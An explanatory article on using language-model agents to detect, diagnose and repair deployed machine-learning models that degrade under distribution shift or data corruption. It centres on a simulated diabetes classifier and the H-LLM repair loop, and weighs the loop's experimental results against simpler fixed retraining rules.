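# Automated repair of deployed machine-learning models by language-model agents

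## Why deployed models fail and what an automated repair loop does

A machine-learning model learns a relation between inputs and an outcome from past records. It becomes a *deployed model* when an organisation puts it into service and people or other programs begin to act on its predictions. Its accuracy then depends on new cases resembling the old ones, and often they stop doing so. Ordinary software tends to break when somebody edits it, but a learned model can get worse without any edit. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes how behaviour that depends on code, data and model together degrades silently as real conditions diverge from the training data. Engineers have usually dealt with this by hand or with fixed rules. Since about 2024, researchers have also tried using a language model to look for the cause, propose several corrections, test them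 and install the best.

*Self-Healing Machine Learning* (Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2024) simulates a hospital classifier to study what should happen when a deployed model begins to err. The classifier predicts diabetes from eight inputs: HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months), fasting glucose, age, body mass index, blood pressure, cholesterol, insulin and physical activity. The paper starts from four things an engineer might do: retrain on part of the data, change the type of model, remove corrupt values, or add inputs. The right choice depends on what went wrong, and quite different faults can make accuracy fall in the same way.

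When the definition of a disease changes, a classifier fitted to the old labels needs retraining on recent ones. In June 1997, for example, the American Diabetes Association lowered its fasting-glucose cut-off for diabetes from 140 to 126 mg/dL, during the follow-up used in *A clinical diabetes risk prediction model for prediabetic women*. A patient whose fasting glucose stayed at 130 mg/dL met the criterion only after the change.

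Suppose instead that the laboratory's software starts sending HbA1c in mmol/mol rather than per cent. *Effects of Age and Sex in the Diagnosis of Type 2 Diabetes* gives the diagnostic threshold as 6.5%, or 48 mmol/mol, so a healthy patient's reading is now near 39. The patients have not changed, so the repair should correct the HbA1c values.

A new clinic may start referring patients who take steroids, which raise glucose. None of the eight inputs records medication, so retraining on them cannot add that information, and the model needs another column. Changing the model type helps in a narrower case, when the current model cannot represent how risk varies with an input. For example, risk may climb with age and then flatten, and the hospital may have begun to admit much older people. Changing the model type may be the least promising of the four repairs for diabetes. In *Machine Learning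 with Social Determinants of Health for Cross-Sectional Diabetes Classification*, nine algorithms, from penalised logistic regression to boosted ensembles, separated cases about equally well, and larger gains came only with inputs on healthcare use and other illnesses.

### Shift and corruption

Write x for a patient's inputs and y for the outcome, P for the distribution behind the training data and P′ for the one the model meets now. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the two. Rauba and colleagues distinguish three main mechanisms:

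- **Covariate shift:** P′(x) ≠ P(x), while P′(y | x) = P(y | x). Different patients arrive, but a given set of readings carries the same risk as before.
- **Label shift:** P′(y) ≠ P(y), while P′(x | y) = P(x | y). The disease becomes more or less common, and the people who have it look as they always did.
- **Concept drift:** P′(y | x) ≠ P(y | x). The same readings now go with a different risk.

Covariate shift can harm a model because real models are accurate on the kinds of cases that were common in training and poor on others. If a hospital's classifier was trained on few twenty-year-olds, its error rate may rise when the hospital suddenly starts treating many of them.

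*Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) illustrates label shift with a pneumonia model trained on summer X-rays and used in winter, when more patients have the disease. If the new proportion of patients with the disease is known, *Shift Happens* (2021) notes, Bayes' theorem can correct the predictions without retraining. The correction multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the new odds of the disease in the population and divides by the old odds. If diabetes goes from 10% of patients to 20%, the factor is (0.2/0.8) ÷ (0.1/0.9) = 2.25, and a predicted probability of 30% becomes about 49%.

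The categories in this list overlap. Label shift usually changes P(y | x) too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out, so it generally counts as concept drift. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone is not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of x and y, which is what "distribution shift" means above.

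In *data corruption*, an upstream fault falsifies the recorded values, but the relation the model should learn doesn't change. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls adapting to corruption "an error rather than a repair". However, the model receives only the recorded value r, never the true value x. A fault that changes how x is recorded as r also changes P(y | r), which looks exactly like concept drift in the data.

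Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured how a wrong guess about the source of a data shift affects estimates of a model's performance. They estimated the current F1-score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) of a classifier that predicted which subscribers would leave a music service, without using current labels. Importance weighting, which assumes that the population has changed, was off by 0.01 on average when users really had become less active. It was off by 0.16 when a failed database join had written zeros into the activity columns of half the rows, whereas assuming that nothing had changed would have been off by 0.09. Optimal transport, which assumes that the population has not changed, was off by 0.05 on the failed join and by 0.41 on the real change in behaviour.

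A model retrained on corrupt data learns the fault, and the harm depends on the kind of fault. If every HbA1c value arrives in the new unit, a retrained classifier may predict well until someone fixes the laboratory interface, and then fail on every patient. If half the values arrive in the new unit, the column mixes two incompatible scales. If the fault writes zeros, the information is lost, and the model learns to ignore one of its best predictors. However, retraining on corrupt data sometimes apparently does less harm than guarding against it. Sadeghian and colleagues built a data stream with a corrupted episode, expecting a policy that could restore the old model to beat policies that simply retrained, but the retraining policies did better.

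Corruption is harder to tell from drift when it affects the labels. Many hospital models take y from the diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, which *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes as more exposed to policy changes than labels computed from laboratory values. If the coding department stops recording diabetes as a secondary diagnosis, P′(y | x) falls in the records just as it would if a committee had raised the diagnostic threshold. The coding change is corruption and the committee's decision is drift, but the data may contain nothing to distinguish them, so someone has to know which relation the model should learn.

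Problems in the data feed are not rare, at least in hospitals. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during that time, but all four systems got worse. In one that predicts clinical deterioration, the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be, fell from 1.01 to 0.71. Missing inputs correlated with the decline in every system, while changes in patient demographics had no clear association with it in any. These are correlations from one institution, and late or missing values are a milder problem than false ones, but the results suggest checking the data pipeline before looking for changes in the patients.

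### The fixed responses

Engineers usually respond to a decaying model with a few fixed rules. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) separates periodic retraining, which follows the calendar, from informed retraining, which is triggered by a drift detector. The detector is a program that tests whether incoming data or the model's error rate has changed by more than chance would explain. Either way, the engineer must decide whether to train on the full history or on a sliding window of the newest cases. Lu and colleagues note that a short window reflects the present better, while a long one gives the model more to learn from. Another approach keeps old models and combines their predictions in a vote weighted by each model's recent accuracy.

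Each rule makes an assumption about the data. Updating on a fixed schedule works if the model doesn't degrade faster than the schedule allows for and the data collected since the last update are fit to learn from. Updating when an alarm detects a change also assumes that the change calls for an update, a premise that Sadeghian and colleagues find throughout the research on drift but rarely stated explicitly. A sliding window works if the recent data come from a single regime. Stored models are useful when old conditions return, as with seasonal illness, but help little when the hospital meets something new.

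Rauba and colleagues write the bet behind retraining as an inequality. Let f be the *incumbent*, the version now in service, and g the retrained model. Let ℓ be the loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and E′ the average over the current distribution P′. Retraining pays only if

E′[ℓ(g(x), y)] < E′[ℓ(f(x), y)].

In the counterexample, a sensor fault scrambles 80% of the labels in a single batch, and retraining on that batch leaves the hospital worse off than doing nothing. If g is a stored model instead, the same inequality expresses the assumption that past conditions still apply.

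A cleverer retraining trigger does not reliably help either, and how it compares with a fixed schedule depends on the setting. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations with a limited number of retrainings. For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule reached 70.3% accuracy after an abrupt drift, compared with 61.8% for a rule that retrained when errors passed a threshold and 61.4% for a statistical detector. The threshold rule had used most of its retrainings on noise before the drift came. Under recurring drift, both reactive rules did slightly better than the schedule, but the margins were too small to be sure of. When the model, a linear one with immediate labels, updated itself after every case, no retraining policy was worthwhile. *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) reports the reverse for forecasts of computing capacity, where retraining on an alarm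 needed fewer retrainings than a monthly schedule and gave better accuracy overall, though not on every machine. Dasari's streams contained drift but no corruption, so the simulations did not test whether even the winning schedule could cope with a fault like the mislabelled HbA1c column.

### The repair loop

All of these rules specify the response before anyone knows the cause. Rauba and colleagues proposed finding the cause first and then choosing the response, an approach they called self-healing machine learning. Their *repair loop* has four stages.

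1. **Monitoring** takes the batches of data so far and returns a number s between 0 and 1, the likelihood that the model has degraded.
2. **Diagnosis** takes the same batches, plus any background knowledge, and returns ζ, a set of probabilities over a finite list of possible reasons.
3. **Adaptation** is a policy π that draws actions from a set A, with probabilities that depend on ζ. Each action a is a *candidate fix*, a concrete change to the model, its training data or its inputs, and yields a modified model fₐ.
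4. **Testing** scores each fₐ on relevant data.

The goal is to choose the a in A that minimises

E′[ℓ(fₐ(x), y)],

the expected loss on the current distribution. In the paper's illustration, monitoring of the diabetes classifier returns s = 0.95. Diagnosis puts 0.95 on data quality, 0.03 on concept drift and 0.02 on overfitting. The policy draws two fixes: delete biologically implausible records (an age over 200, for instance) and retrain, or add interaction terms so that the model can capture non-linear effects. The first has the lower estimated loss on new data, and the loop installs it.

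This differs from the fixed rules because π depends on ζ. If the diagnosis gives every reason equal probability, it provides no guidance, and the loop can only try generic fixes. In simulations with corrupted columns, a problem that diagnosis ought to catch, Rauba and colleagues got much higher accuracy than the fixed responses did. The idea has since spread to image models. In *LargeMonitor* (2026), a large multimodal model classifies a shift as, for example, a new class, a new domain, corruption or a false alarm. The learner can then skip a corrupted batch that a fixed rule would have trained on.

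The objective is an average, so a fix that helps most patients a little can score very well even if it does not help a few of them at all. It also depends on P′, which nobody can observe directly, so the loop has to use an estimate from labelled cases instead.

How a repair loop divides its data therefore matters. *Training data* are used to fit a model's parameters. *Selection data*, usually called a validation set in textbooks, are labelled cases kept out of the fitting and used to choose among candidates. *Final test data* play no part in proposing, fitting or choosing anything, and are used once, to estimate how good the chosen model is. With 3,000 recently labelled patients, a hospital might fit each fix on 2,000, choose the best on 500 and estimate its accuracy on the remaining 500. The final test is needed because the chosen fix's score on the selection data is partly due to luck in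 which 500 patients were used. The 2024 loop tests its fixes on selection data from the interval between the onset of the shift and the repair, and sets aside no final test data. Recent labels are scarce even before they are divided. In Kopanitsa's hospital, the outcomes for a diagnostic system took two to eight weeks to arrive.

A language model on its own only returns text, so something else has to carry out the fixes it suggests. In the 2024 prototype, GPT-4 suggested dropping records with negative insulin, and a separate interpreter had to turn that suggestion into an operation on the data. Agent frameworks let the model carry out fixes itself. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) lists their promised capabilities as task decomposition, tool use and iterative planning. A *repair agent* is a language model with such tools and permission to use them on the deployed model. It can count the negative values,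 trace which laboratory sent them, write a filter, retrain the model, read the score and try something else. Much of its usefulness comes from these repeated attempts, but they also mean that it may test a hundred fixes on data from the same 500 patients.

Each half of the loop resembles an older technique. Automated machine learning searches over model types, preprocessing steps and settings, and keeps whatever does best on validation data. The loop does the same search and, like automated machine learning, may select a candidate that scored best by chance. Automated program repair generates patches until a program passes its test suite, and researchers found early on that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

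## Detecting a failure and diagnosing its cause

The first step in the repair loop is to detect a failure. For this, H-LLM, the GPT-4 prototype that Rauba and colleagues built, uses the Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* in 2004. The method needs only a record of which predictions were wrong.

1. The model makes a prediction, the true label arrives, and the detector records a hit or an error.
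2. After i cases, the detector computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i).
3. It stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, the detector gives a warning and starts saving cases.
5. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, it raises the alarm. In the original method, a new model then learns from the saved cases alone. If the error rate falls back first, the detector treats the warning as false and the old model stays.

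Suppose the diabetes classifier has misclassified 90 of its first 900 patients. Then p = 0.10 and s = √(0.1 × 0.9/900) = 0.01. If p + s has never been lower, the warning level is 0.12 and the alarm level is 0.13. The laboratory then changes its units, and the classifier starts misclassifying 30% of patients. At 50 patients and 15 errors after the change, p ≈ 0.1105 and s ≈ 0.0102, so their sum is 0.1207 and the detector gives a warning. At 100 patients and 30 errors after the change, the sum is 0.1303 and the alarm goes off.

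Those hundred patients are the *detection delay*. A clinic that sees 20 patients a day would need five days to collect them and might then wait weeks for their diagnoses. The delay grows with the length of the fault-free period, because p averages over the whole history. If the same classifier had seen 9,000 patients at a 10% error rate, the alarm would go off about 290 patients after the fault began, instead of 100. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) describes this loss of sensitivity and lists a variant, the Reactive Drift Detection Method, that reduces it.

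A *false alarm* is an alarm without a real change. Gama and colleagues give the alarm level a confidence of 99% for a single comparison, but the detector repeats the comparison after every patient, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in a long stream is higher. Some later detectors let the operator set the false-alarm rate directly, for example at one per 5,000 cases. In the original tests, the method never raised an alarm on census data from a single point in time, where nothing should have drifted, which is encouraging but is only one dataset.

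A more sensitive detector detects failures sooner but raises more false alarms. Whether late detection or false alarms do more harm depends on what an alarm triggers. *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data* (2015) cites earlier findings that false alarms may hurt accuracy less than late detection does. In H-LLM, an alarm leads to a prompt that includes the sentence "You know for a fact that the model has degraded," even though the monitoring stage was supposed to pass on only a likelihood. After a false alarm, GPT-4 therefore has to explain a failure that never happened, and only the later test of the fixes can catch the mistake.

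Other detectors use a statistical test to compare new inputs with old ones. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, note that these need no labels and can find a shift before it affects accuracy, but they are more prone to false alarms and may need a lot of data. For the hospital, the two kinds of detector are complementary. A test on the inputs would detect HbA1c values of 39 on the first afternoon, weeks before a detector based on the error rate could, but it would miss a new definition of diabetes, because that doesn't change the inputs. It would also flag many harmless changes, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, criticizes most research on shift detection for not assessing the effect on performance at all.

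### How H-LLM forms a diagnosis

After the alarm, ordinary code turns the data into text for GPT-4. For each of the eight inputs, it lists the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and quartiles before and after the shift. It also divides each input into ten bins and computes the classifier's accuracy in each bin. An operator can add background, such as an outside event that might have affected the model.

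GPT-4 then answers a series of prompts. In one, it goes through the inputs, offers a hypothesis and evidence for each, and rates its confidence on a five-step scale from "completely unsure" to "extremely confident". In another, it lists mutually exclusive suspected causes, which can be combinations of inputs. H-LLM samples such prompts repeatedly and calls GPT-4 again to reconsider its answers. In the last prompt, GPT-4 merges the hypotheses and assigns them probabilities that add up to 100%. These probabilities are H-LLM's estimate of ζ, the probability distribution over causes.

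Repeated sampling measures how consistently GPT-4 gives an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. These probabilities also differ from those in the theory. In the paper's illustration, ζ covers reasons such as bad data and concept drift, whereas the probability prompt covers columns. The hospital could know that HbA1c is the problem and still not know whether to convert the values or retrain on them. H-LLM uses a separate prompt to identify general issues, such as outliers or data-entry errors, and scores them from 1 to 10, but those scores are not probabilities.

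Accuracy by bin is most useful when the loss is concentrated in one part of the data, such as patients over 80. If the classifier has become worse for everybody, accuracy drops in the bins of all eight inputs, so each input looks like a possible cause.

### Why the optimal diagnosis has zero entropy

Rauba and colleagues measure the certainty of a diagnosis by its entropy,

H(ζ) = −Σ ζ(z) log ζ(z),

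where the sum runs over the possible causes z. Entropy is zero when one cause has probability 1, and highest when all causes are equally likely. The paper defines the optimal diagnosis as the one that leads to the lowest expected loss after the fix, and proves that its entropy is zero.

The proof assumes that the loop first draws a cause z with probability ζ(z) and then draws a fix suited to that cause. Let r(z) be the expected loss of a fix drawn for z. The expected loss of the whole procedure is then

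Σ ζ(z) r(z),

a weighted average of the r(z). No weighted average can be lower than its smallest term, so the best choice of weights puts everything on the cause with the smallest r(z). (If two causes tie, splitting the weight between them does equally well.)

Suppose fixes for a unit error would leave the classifier with a loss of 0.10, fixes for missing medication data 0.25, and fixes for a changed definition 0.30. A diagnosis that assigns these causes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% gives an expected loss of 0.17. Certainty about the unit error lowers this to 0.10, but certainty about the changed definition, which also has zero entropy, raises it to 0.30. That is worse than the 0.22 from splitting the probability equally. With eight possible causes, seven of the eight fully confident diagnoses are wrong unless there are ties. The theorem describes what a loop should conclude if it already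 knew every r(z), so it does not justify pushing a language model towards confidence when it lacks that knowledge.

The optimal diagnosis may be false. If the real cause is a missing steroid column and the hospital can't obtain medication records, fixes for that cause may achieve nothing, and the smallest r(z) may belong to another cause whose fix happens to help. The proof also concerns a single fix drawn at random, whereas H-LLM draws several and keeps the one that tests best. With several draws, it makes sense to try fixes for more than one cause. For example, if the loop assigns 60% probability to one cause and 40% to another, it can try a fix for each.

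### What the diagnosis experiment measured

To test the diagnoses, Rauba and colleagues multiplied some of the values in one column by a constant and asked GPT-4 for the probability that each of the eight input columns was the corrupted one. They scored its answer by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth, which measures how far apart two distributions are, so lower is better. Because only one column was corrupted, the divergence equals −ln q, where q is the probability GPT-4 gave that column. Equal guesses (q = 1/8) score 2.08. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 gave the corrupted column, age, a probability of 40%, which would score 0.92. Scores improved as the corruption affected more values or multiplied them by a larger factor.

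That result is real, but the fault was easy to find, because multiplying a few ages by a large number changes the maximum age, which the prompt includes. The experiment also did not test whether GPT-4 could tell corruption from drift, since every trial contained corruption. The paper also wrongly describes the score for equal guesses as the worst possible. A confident mistake that leaves 1% for the true column scores 4.6, which is worse.

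A follow-up corrupted several columns at once, and the divergence generally fell as the number of corrupt columns grew. This is much weaker evidence of skill, because the divergence would also fall if the model made no diagnosis and gave all eight columns equal probability. If n columns are corrupt and the true distribution gives each a probability of 1/n, equal guesses score ln(8/n), which falls to zero at n = 8. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge this for the case where all eight columns were corrupt. H-LLM gave equal guesses there because it had no information, and it got a perfect score.

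The appendix reproduces what GPT-4 wrote when no input stood out. Mean HbA1c had risen from 5.699 to 5.730, about 6% of a standard deviation, and mean insulin from 84.667 to 84.925, less than 1%. GPT-4 cited these changes, along with the general fall in accuracy, and marked all eight inputs "Extremely Confident". The prompt reserves that label for "overwhelming evidence", but it also contains the instruction "Prioritize making more confident beliefs. Avoid being uncertain." Rauba and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the overconfidence came from this instruction.

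The last step then converted the eight ratings to 12.5% each, which the paper presents as H-LLM correctly indicating that it had no evidence against any particular column. The conversion did correct the inflated ratings in this case, but only because they were all equally inflated. If GPT-4 had been extremely confident about insulin alone, based on the same 1%, the error would have carried over into ζ.

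GPT-4 flagged negative insulin values as a data error with the maximum confidence of 10. It was right that the values are implausible, since no patient has negative insulin. But the simulator draws insulin from a normal distribution with mean 85 and standard deviation 45, so about 3% of values are negative even before the shift. Their presence therefore does not explain why accuracy fell afterward, which is what a diagnosis has to do.

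### Attributing the loss to particular distributions

Statistical methods can calculate how much of a fall in performance each change accounts for. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. They use it to split the data into mechanisms, such as the distribution of age, or of glucose given age. By reweighting old cases to resemble the new ones, they estimate what the model's loss would be if each mechanism, alone and in every combination, switched from its old form to its new one.

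Suppose the classifier's loss rose from 0.10 to 0.20 after both the patients' ages and the link between the inputs and diabetes changed. The loss would be 0.13 if only the ages had changed and 0.14 if only the link had. The change in age therefore adds 0.03 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes second, so its share of the increase is the average, 0.045. The same calculation gives the change in the link a share of 0.055, and the two shares add up to the full increase of 0.10. These averages are called *Shapley values*, and they come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide the gains of a joint venture.

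Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained the model on patients from hospitals in the American Midwest, leaving out some of the older ones, and applied it in the South. The method attributed 29.5% of the extra loss to age, using only 250 Southern patients. Based on this diagnosis, they added older Midwestern patients and retrained the model, which removed 36.6% of the performance drop and worked better than the generic response of retraining on the Southern patients or on both groups merged.

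The method needs a correct causal graph, which cannot always be learned from the data. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one input x and one outcome y. In one version y causes x and the average y rises, while in the other x causes y and the average x rises. In both versions the model's loss increases by (1 − φ)²(μ₂² − μ₁²), where φ is the slope of the model and μ₁ and μ₂ are the old and new averages, but the increase should be attributed to y in the first version and to x in the second.

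The method also requires the new values to lie within the range of the old ones, because reweighting can't produce cases that never occurred. It therefore can't handle the HbA1c unit change, since the old data contain no readings near 39. A language model that knows both units could recognise that problem from the column's mean. But the method would not have been misled by the tiny changes that GPT-4 called overwhelming, because it attributes a failure to a mechanism only if changing that mechanism affects the loss. A sensible repair agent would use its background knowledge to check the method's assumptions and run the calculation where they hold.

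### How well newer models find causes

In H-LLM, GPT-4 saw only a fixed summary. More recent agents can query the data themselves. Several benchmarks from 2026 test how well agents trace faults, but they cover data pipelines and computer services rather than classifiers whose performance is decaying.

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) planted faults in working databases and asked agents to name the faulty object from a symptom further downstream, such as a revenue figure that was too low because an exchange rate was out of date. Seven proprietary models, all available by early July 2026, named the right object 48% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 68.8%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash worst, at 19.5%. Stronger models were better at finding duplicate records and wrong joins, but missing values and renamed columns were hard for all of them. The difficulty with missing values is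 a concern for hospitals like Kopanitsa's, where missing inputs accompanied the decline.

The benchmark also checks whether the agent looked at the evidence. On average across models, the agent had inspected less than half of the objects on the path from fault to symptom in 18% of its correct answers. (The grader accepts only one path, so some of these investigations may have been sound.) All 75 such answers came from cases with an explicit failure, where the error text can reveal the cause. In all 105 correct answers about silent faults, the agent had inspected at least half of the objects. Classifiers degrade silently, so wrong diagnoses may be a bigger problem for them than lucky guesses.

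In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on another. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 agent runs and found that agents in failed investigations often moved away from the affected services or did not use decisive evidence. A prototype that guards against the recurring mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

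A coding agent can identify faulty components much better than simple statistics can. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), which covers 90 service faults, the coding agent Codex scored 77.2% at this task. A one-shot prompt scored 65.3%, and N-sigma, a rule that looks for readings far outside their usual range, scored 38.9%. On one group of ten faults, however, the rule scored 80% and Codex 85%, so it is worth running a simple check first. Five purpose-built language-model agents did worse than the one-shot prompt, and one scored 15.6%.

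A repair agent's problem is harder than a DataTrace task in one respect, because the agent may have to conclude that the pipeline is fine and the world has changed. Every DataTrace task contains a fault, so an agent tested on it never has to reach that conclusion.

### When the data fit two causes

However well an agent reasons, it can't tell two causes apart from the records alone if both would produce the same records. Suppose that diabetes means a true HbA1c of at least 6.5%, and the laboratory's analyser starts reading 0.3 points too low. The patients with diabetes are now those recorded at 6.2 or above. Now suppose instead that the analyser is fine, but the new patients' true values are 0.3 points lower and a committee has reduced the threshold to 6.2. The table of readings and diagnoses is identical in both cases, and so is every statistic that an agent could compute from it. The first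 explanation involves one change instead of two, which is a reason to favour it, but that reason isn't based on the data in the table.

The first explanation calls for adding 0.3 to the readings until somebody recalibrates the analyser, and the second for retraining the model. Telling them apart requires a measurement for which they predict different results. An easy one is to run a control sample of known HbA1c through the analyser, where a result 0.3 points too low would confirm the first explanation. Collecting more patient records of the same kind would not help, because both explanations fit them equally well.

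The same approach works for the other confusions in the diabetes example. If recorded diagnoses have fallen, a clinician can check a sample of charts against the current definition of diabetes. Finding patients who meet the definition but have no diabetes code suggests a coding fault, while a real change is more likely if the codes match the charts. If the hospital suspects that the new clinic's steroid patients explain the errors, it can check the medication records for a few hundred cases to see whether the errors are concentrated among people who take steroids.

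Sometimes an agent can test a diagnosis without new measurements by recreating the suspected cause. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for failures of AI agents. It builds new tasks that keep the suspected trigger and change the rest, then checks whether the same mistake returns. To test whether a unit change caused the classifier's errors, a repair agent could take clean records from before the alarm, convert their HbA1c values to mmol/mol, and run the deployed classifier on them. If the resulting errors look nothing like the current ones, the unit change is not the whole explanation. If they match, the diagnosis gains support, but another cause could still produce the same errors. The analyser and committee explanations would both pass this test, so the hospital would still need the control sample.

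## Proposing fixes and carrying them out

A repair loop must turn its diagnosis into changes that a computer can make. There are two main designs. In one, a programmer defines a set of possible changes in advance and the language model fills in the details, such as which records to delete. In the other, the language model works as a coding agent that writes and runs its own programs, so it can make any change that its permissions allow.

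The designs differ in how many of the possible fixes they can reach. For the diabetes classifier, the possibilities include these:

| What the fix changes | Example | What it does for new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming values | Convert HbA1c from mmol/mol to per cent | Corrects each reading before the classifier sees it |
| Training records | Delete records with impossible ages and retrain | Improves the classifier, but a new patient with a wrong age still gets a poor prediction |
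| Training period | Retrain only on patients diagnosed under the new definition | Makes predictions follow the new definition |
| Type of model | Replace a logistic regression with boosted trees | Helps if the old model could not represent the relation |
| Available inputs | Add a column for steroid use | Helps only if the hospital records medication for every new patient |
| Routing | Train a separate model for patients over 80 | Changes predictions for that group alone |

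Even one row of this table covers many candidate fixes. If a loop may delete records above or below any of ten thresholds on each of the eight inputs, there are 160 possible filters and 12,720 possible pairs. Retraining and testing a classifier for each would be slow, and the best score would probably depend heavily on chance. The language model can narrow these down to a dozen or so that make sense given the diagnosis.

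### H-LLM's menu

Rauba and colleagues gave H-LLM three kinds of proposal: general advice, removal of suspect records, and separate models for parts of the data.

General advice might be to add inputs that capture the season. The experiments often had no way to follow such advice, so the menu also has the two narrower options. The prompt for this stage is to suggest "possible reasons why the model might have failed", which is closer to a second diagnosis than a request for fixes. If the new clinic's steroid patients were causing the errors, H-LLM could at best recommend that someone else collect medication records.

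To propose removals, GPT-4 receives the suspected issues and the summary statistics from before and after the shift, and names subgroups whose deletion might improve performance. In the paper's example it named ten. Two are defined by impossible values, negative insulin and negative physical activity. Others describe real people, such as patients over 85 or with a body mass index above 39.6. One filter would delete everyone with fasting glucose above 154 mg/dL. The diagnostic cut-off for diabetes is 126, so this filter would remove some of the clearest cases from the training data.

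Apart from the impossible values, the only reason GPT-4 gave each time was that the column's maximum had risen or its minimum had fallen, perhaps because of outliers or errors. This is weak evidence, because if two samples of equal size come from an unchanged population, the second has the higher maximum half the time.

For separate models, GPT-4 is used to list subgroups that might need their own classifier. Its example answer includes several groups from the removal list, among them patients over 85, patients under 12 and patients with a body mass index below about 12.8. The two answers therefore propose both deleting these patients' records as errors and training models on them, and the summary statistics are not enough to determine which is right. Another suggested subgroup has insulin below −79.81. Under the simulator's settings, only about one record in 8,000 is that low, so 100,000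 patients would supply about a dozen training cases, all with impossible insulin values.

For removals, the interpreter that carries out GPT-4's proposals works with short filter expressions, such as age above 187.8, or age above 187.8 together with body mass index above 94.0. The loop then goes through the following steps:

1. Ordinary code deletes the records that match one filter.
2. It retrains the classifier on the remaining records.
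3. It scores the retrained classifier on the selection data.
4. After repeating this for every filter, it installs the best classifier, or keeps the incumbent if none does better.

A narrow interpreter is safer than an unrestricted one, because a filter can delete rows from a training table but can't overwrite a file or change how the hospital's software runs. It also rules out good fixes, such as converting units. One of the filters in the paper deletes records with HbA1c above 21.55. After the laboratory's switch to mmol/mol, a healthy patient's reading is near 39, so this filter would delete practically every new patient's record, even though the readings only need to be converted.

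### H-LLM's results, and what they were compared with

In their main experiment, Rauba and colleagues simulated 100,000 patients under one relation between the inputs and diabetes, then another 100,000 under a different one. A higher HbA1c raises the risk of diabetes in the first population but lowers it in the second. They also corrupted the second population's data by multiplying some values in some columns by a constant.

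They compared H-LLM with four fixed responses: leaving the classifier alone, retraining it on the latest batch after an alarm, retraining it regularly on a sliding window, and combining old and new classifiers in a weighted vote. With three columns corrupted, the accuracies were as follows:

| Share of values corrupted in each column | H-LLM | Best fixed response | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
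| 1% | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

About half of the simulated patients have diabetes, so guessing would score about 0.50. H-LLM has a large lead of 20 points at 5% corruption but no lead at 30%, and at 50% no method does much better than guessing. Scores also fall when more columns are corrupted. With 5% of values corrupted, H-LLM led by 0.95 to 0.72 when one column was affected and by 0.68 to 0.54 when all eight were.

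Much of this decline is probably unavoidable for a fix that only cleans the training data, because new patients' records still contain corrupt values. If corruption affects the three columns independently, 86% of records are clean at the 5% level, 51% at 20% and 12.5% at 50%. A classifier that was right about every clean record and guessed on the others would score 0.93, 0.76 and 0.56. H-LLM's scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.52 are only a little lower.

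The comparison was favourable to H-LLM, however, because Rauba and colleagues injected a kind of corruption that the menu could remove, and none of the fixed responses had a cleaning step. Removing corrupt data was the winning strategy in every case. The corrupt values were also easy to find. In the simulator HbA1c has a mean of 5.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the filter at 21.55 lies about 32 standard deviations above the mean, and the age filter at 187.8 lies more than 11 above. A rule that drops any value more than six standard deviations from its old mean would catch all of these without a language model. The experiment therefore shows that cleaning corrupt data before retraining is much better than not cleaning it, but not that a language model has to do the cleaning.

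When Rauba and colleagues switched off H-LLM's diagnosis stage, accuracy fell from 76% to 52%, the same as with no repair. This shows that H-LLM's proposals depend on its diagnosis. It doesn't show that H-LLM does better than a fixed outlier rule, which needs no diagnosis, because the experiment did not include one. A wider comparison on the diabetes task added five algorithms designed for data streams, and H-LLM's lead was smaller. H-LLM scored 0.76, a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as cases arrive) 0.70 and an adaptive random forest 0.69, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.10.

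Rauba and colleagues also tested H-LLM on five public datasets on flight delays, poker hands, weather, electricity prices and forest types. They multiplied randomly chosen columns in the test data by a constant and delayed the labels. Here H-LLM could restore the original values by reversing the multiplication, an option it lacked in the diabetes task. With the number of corrupt columns held constant, its lead over the best fixed response ranged from 2 points on flight delays (0.56 against 0.54) to 21 points on poker hands (0.70 against 0.49) and forest types (0.73 against 0.52).

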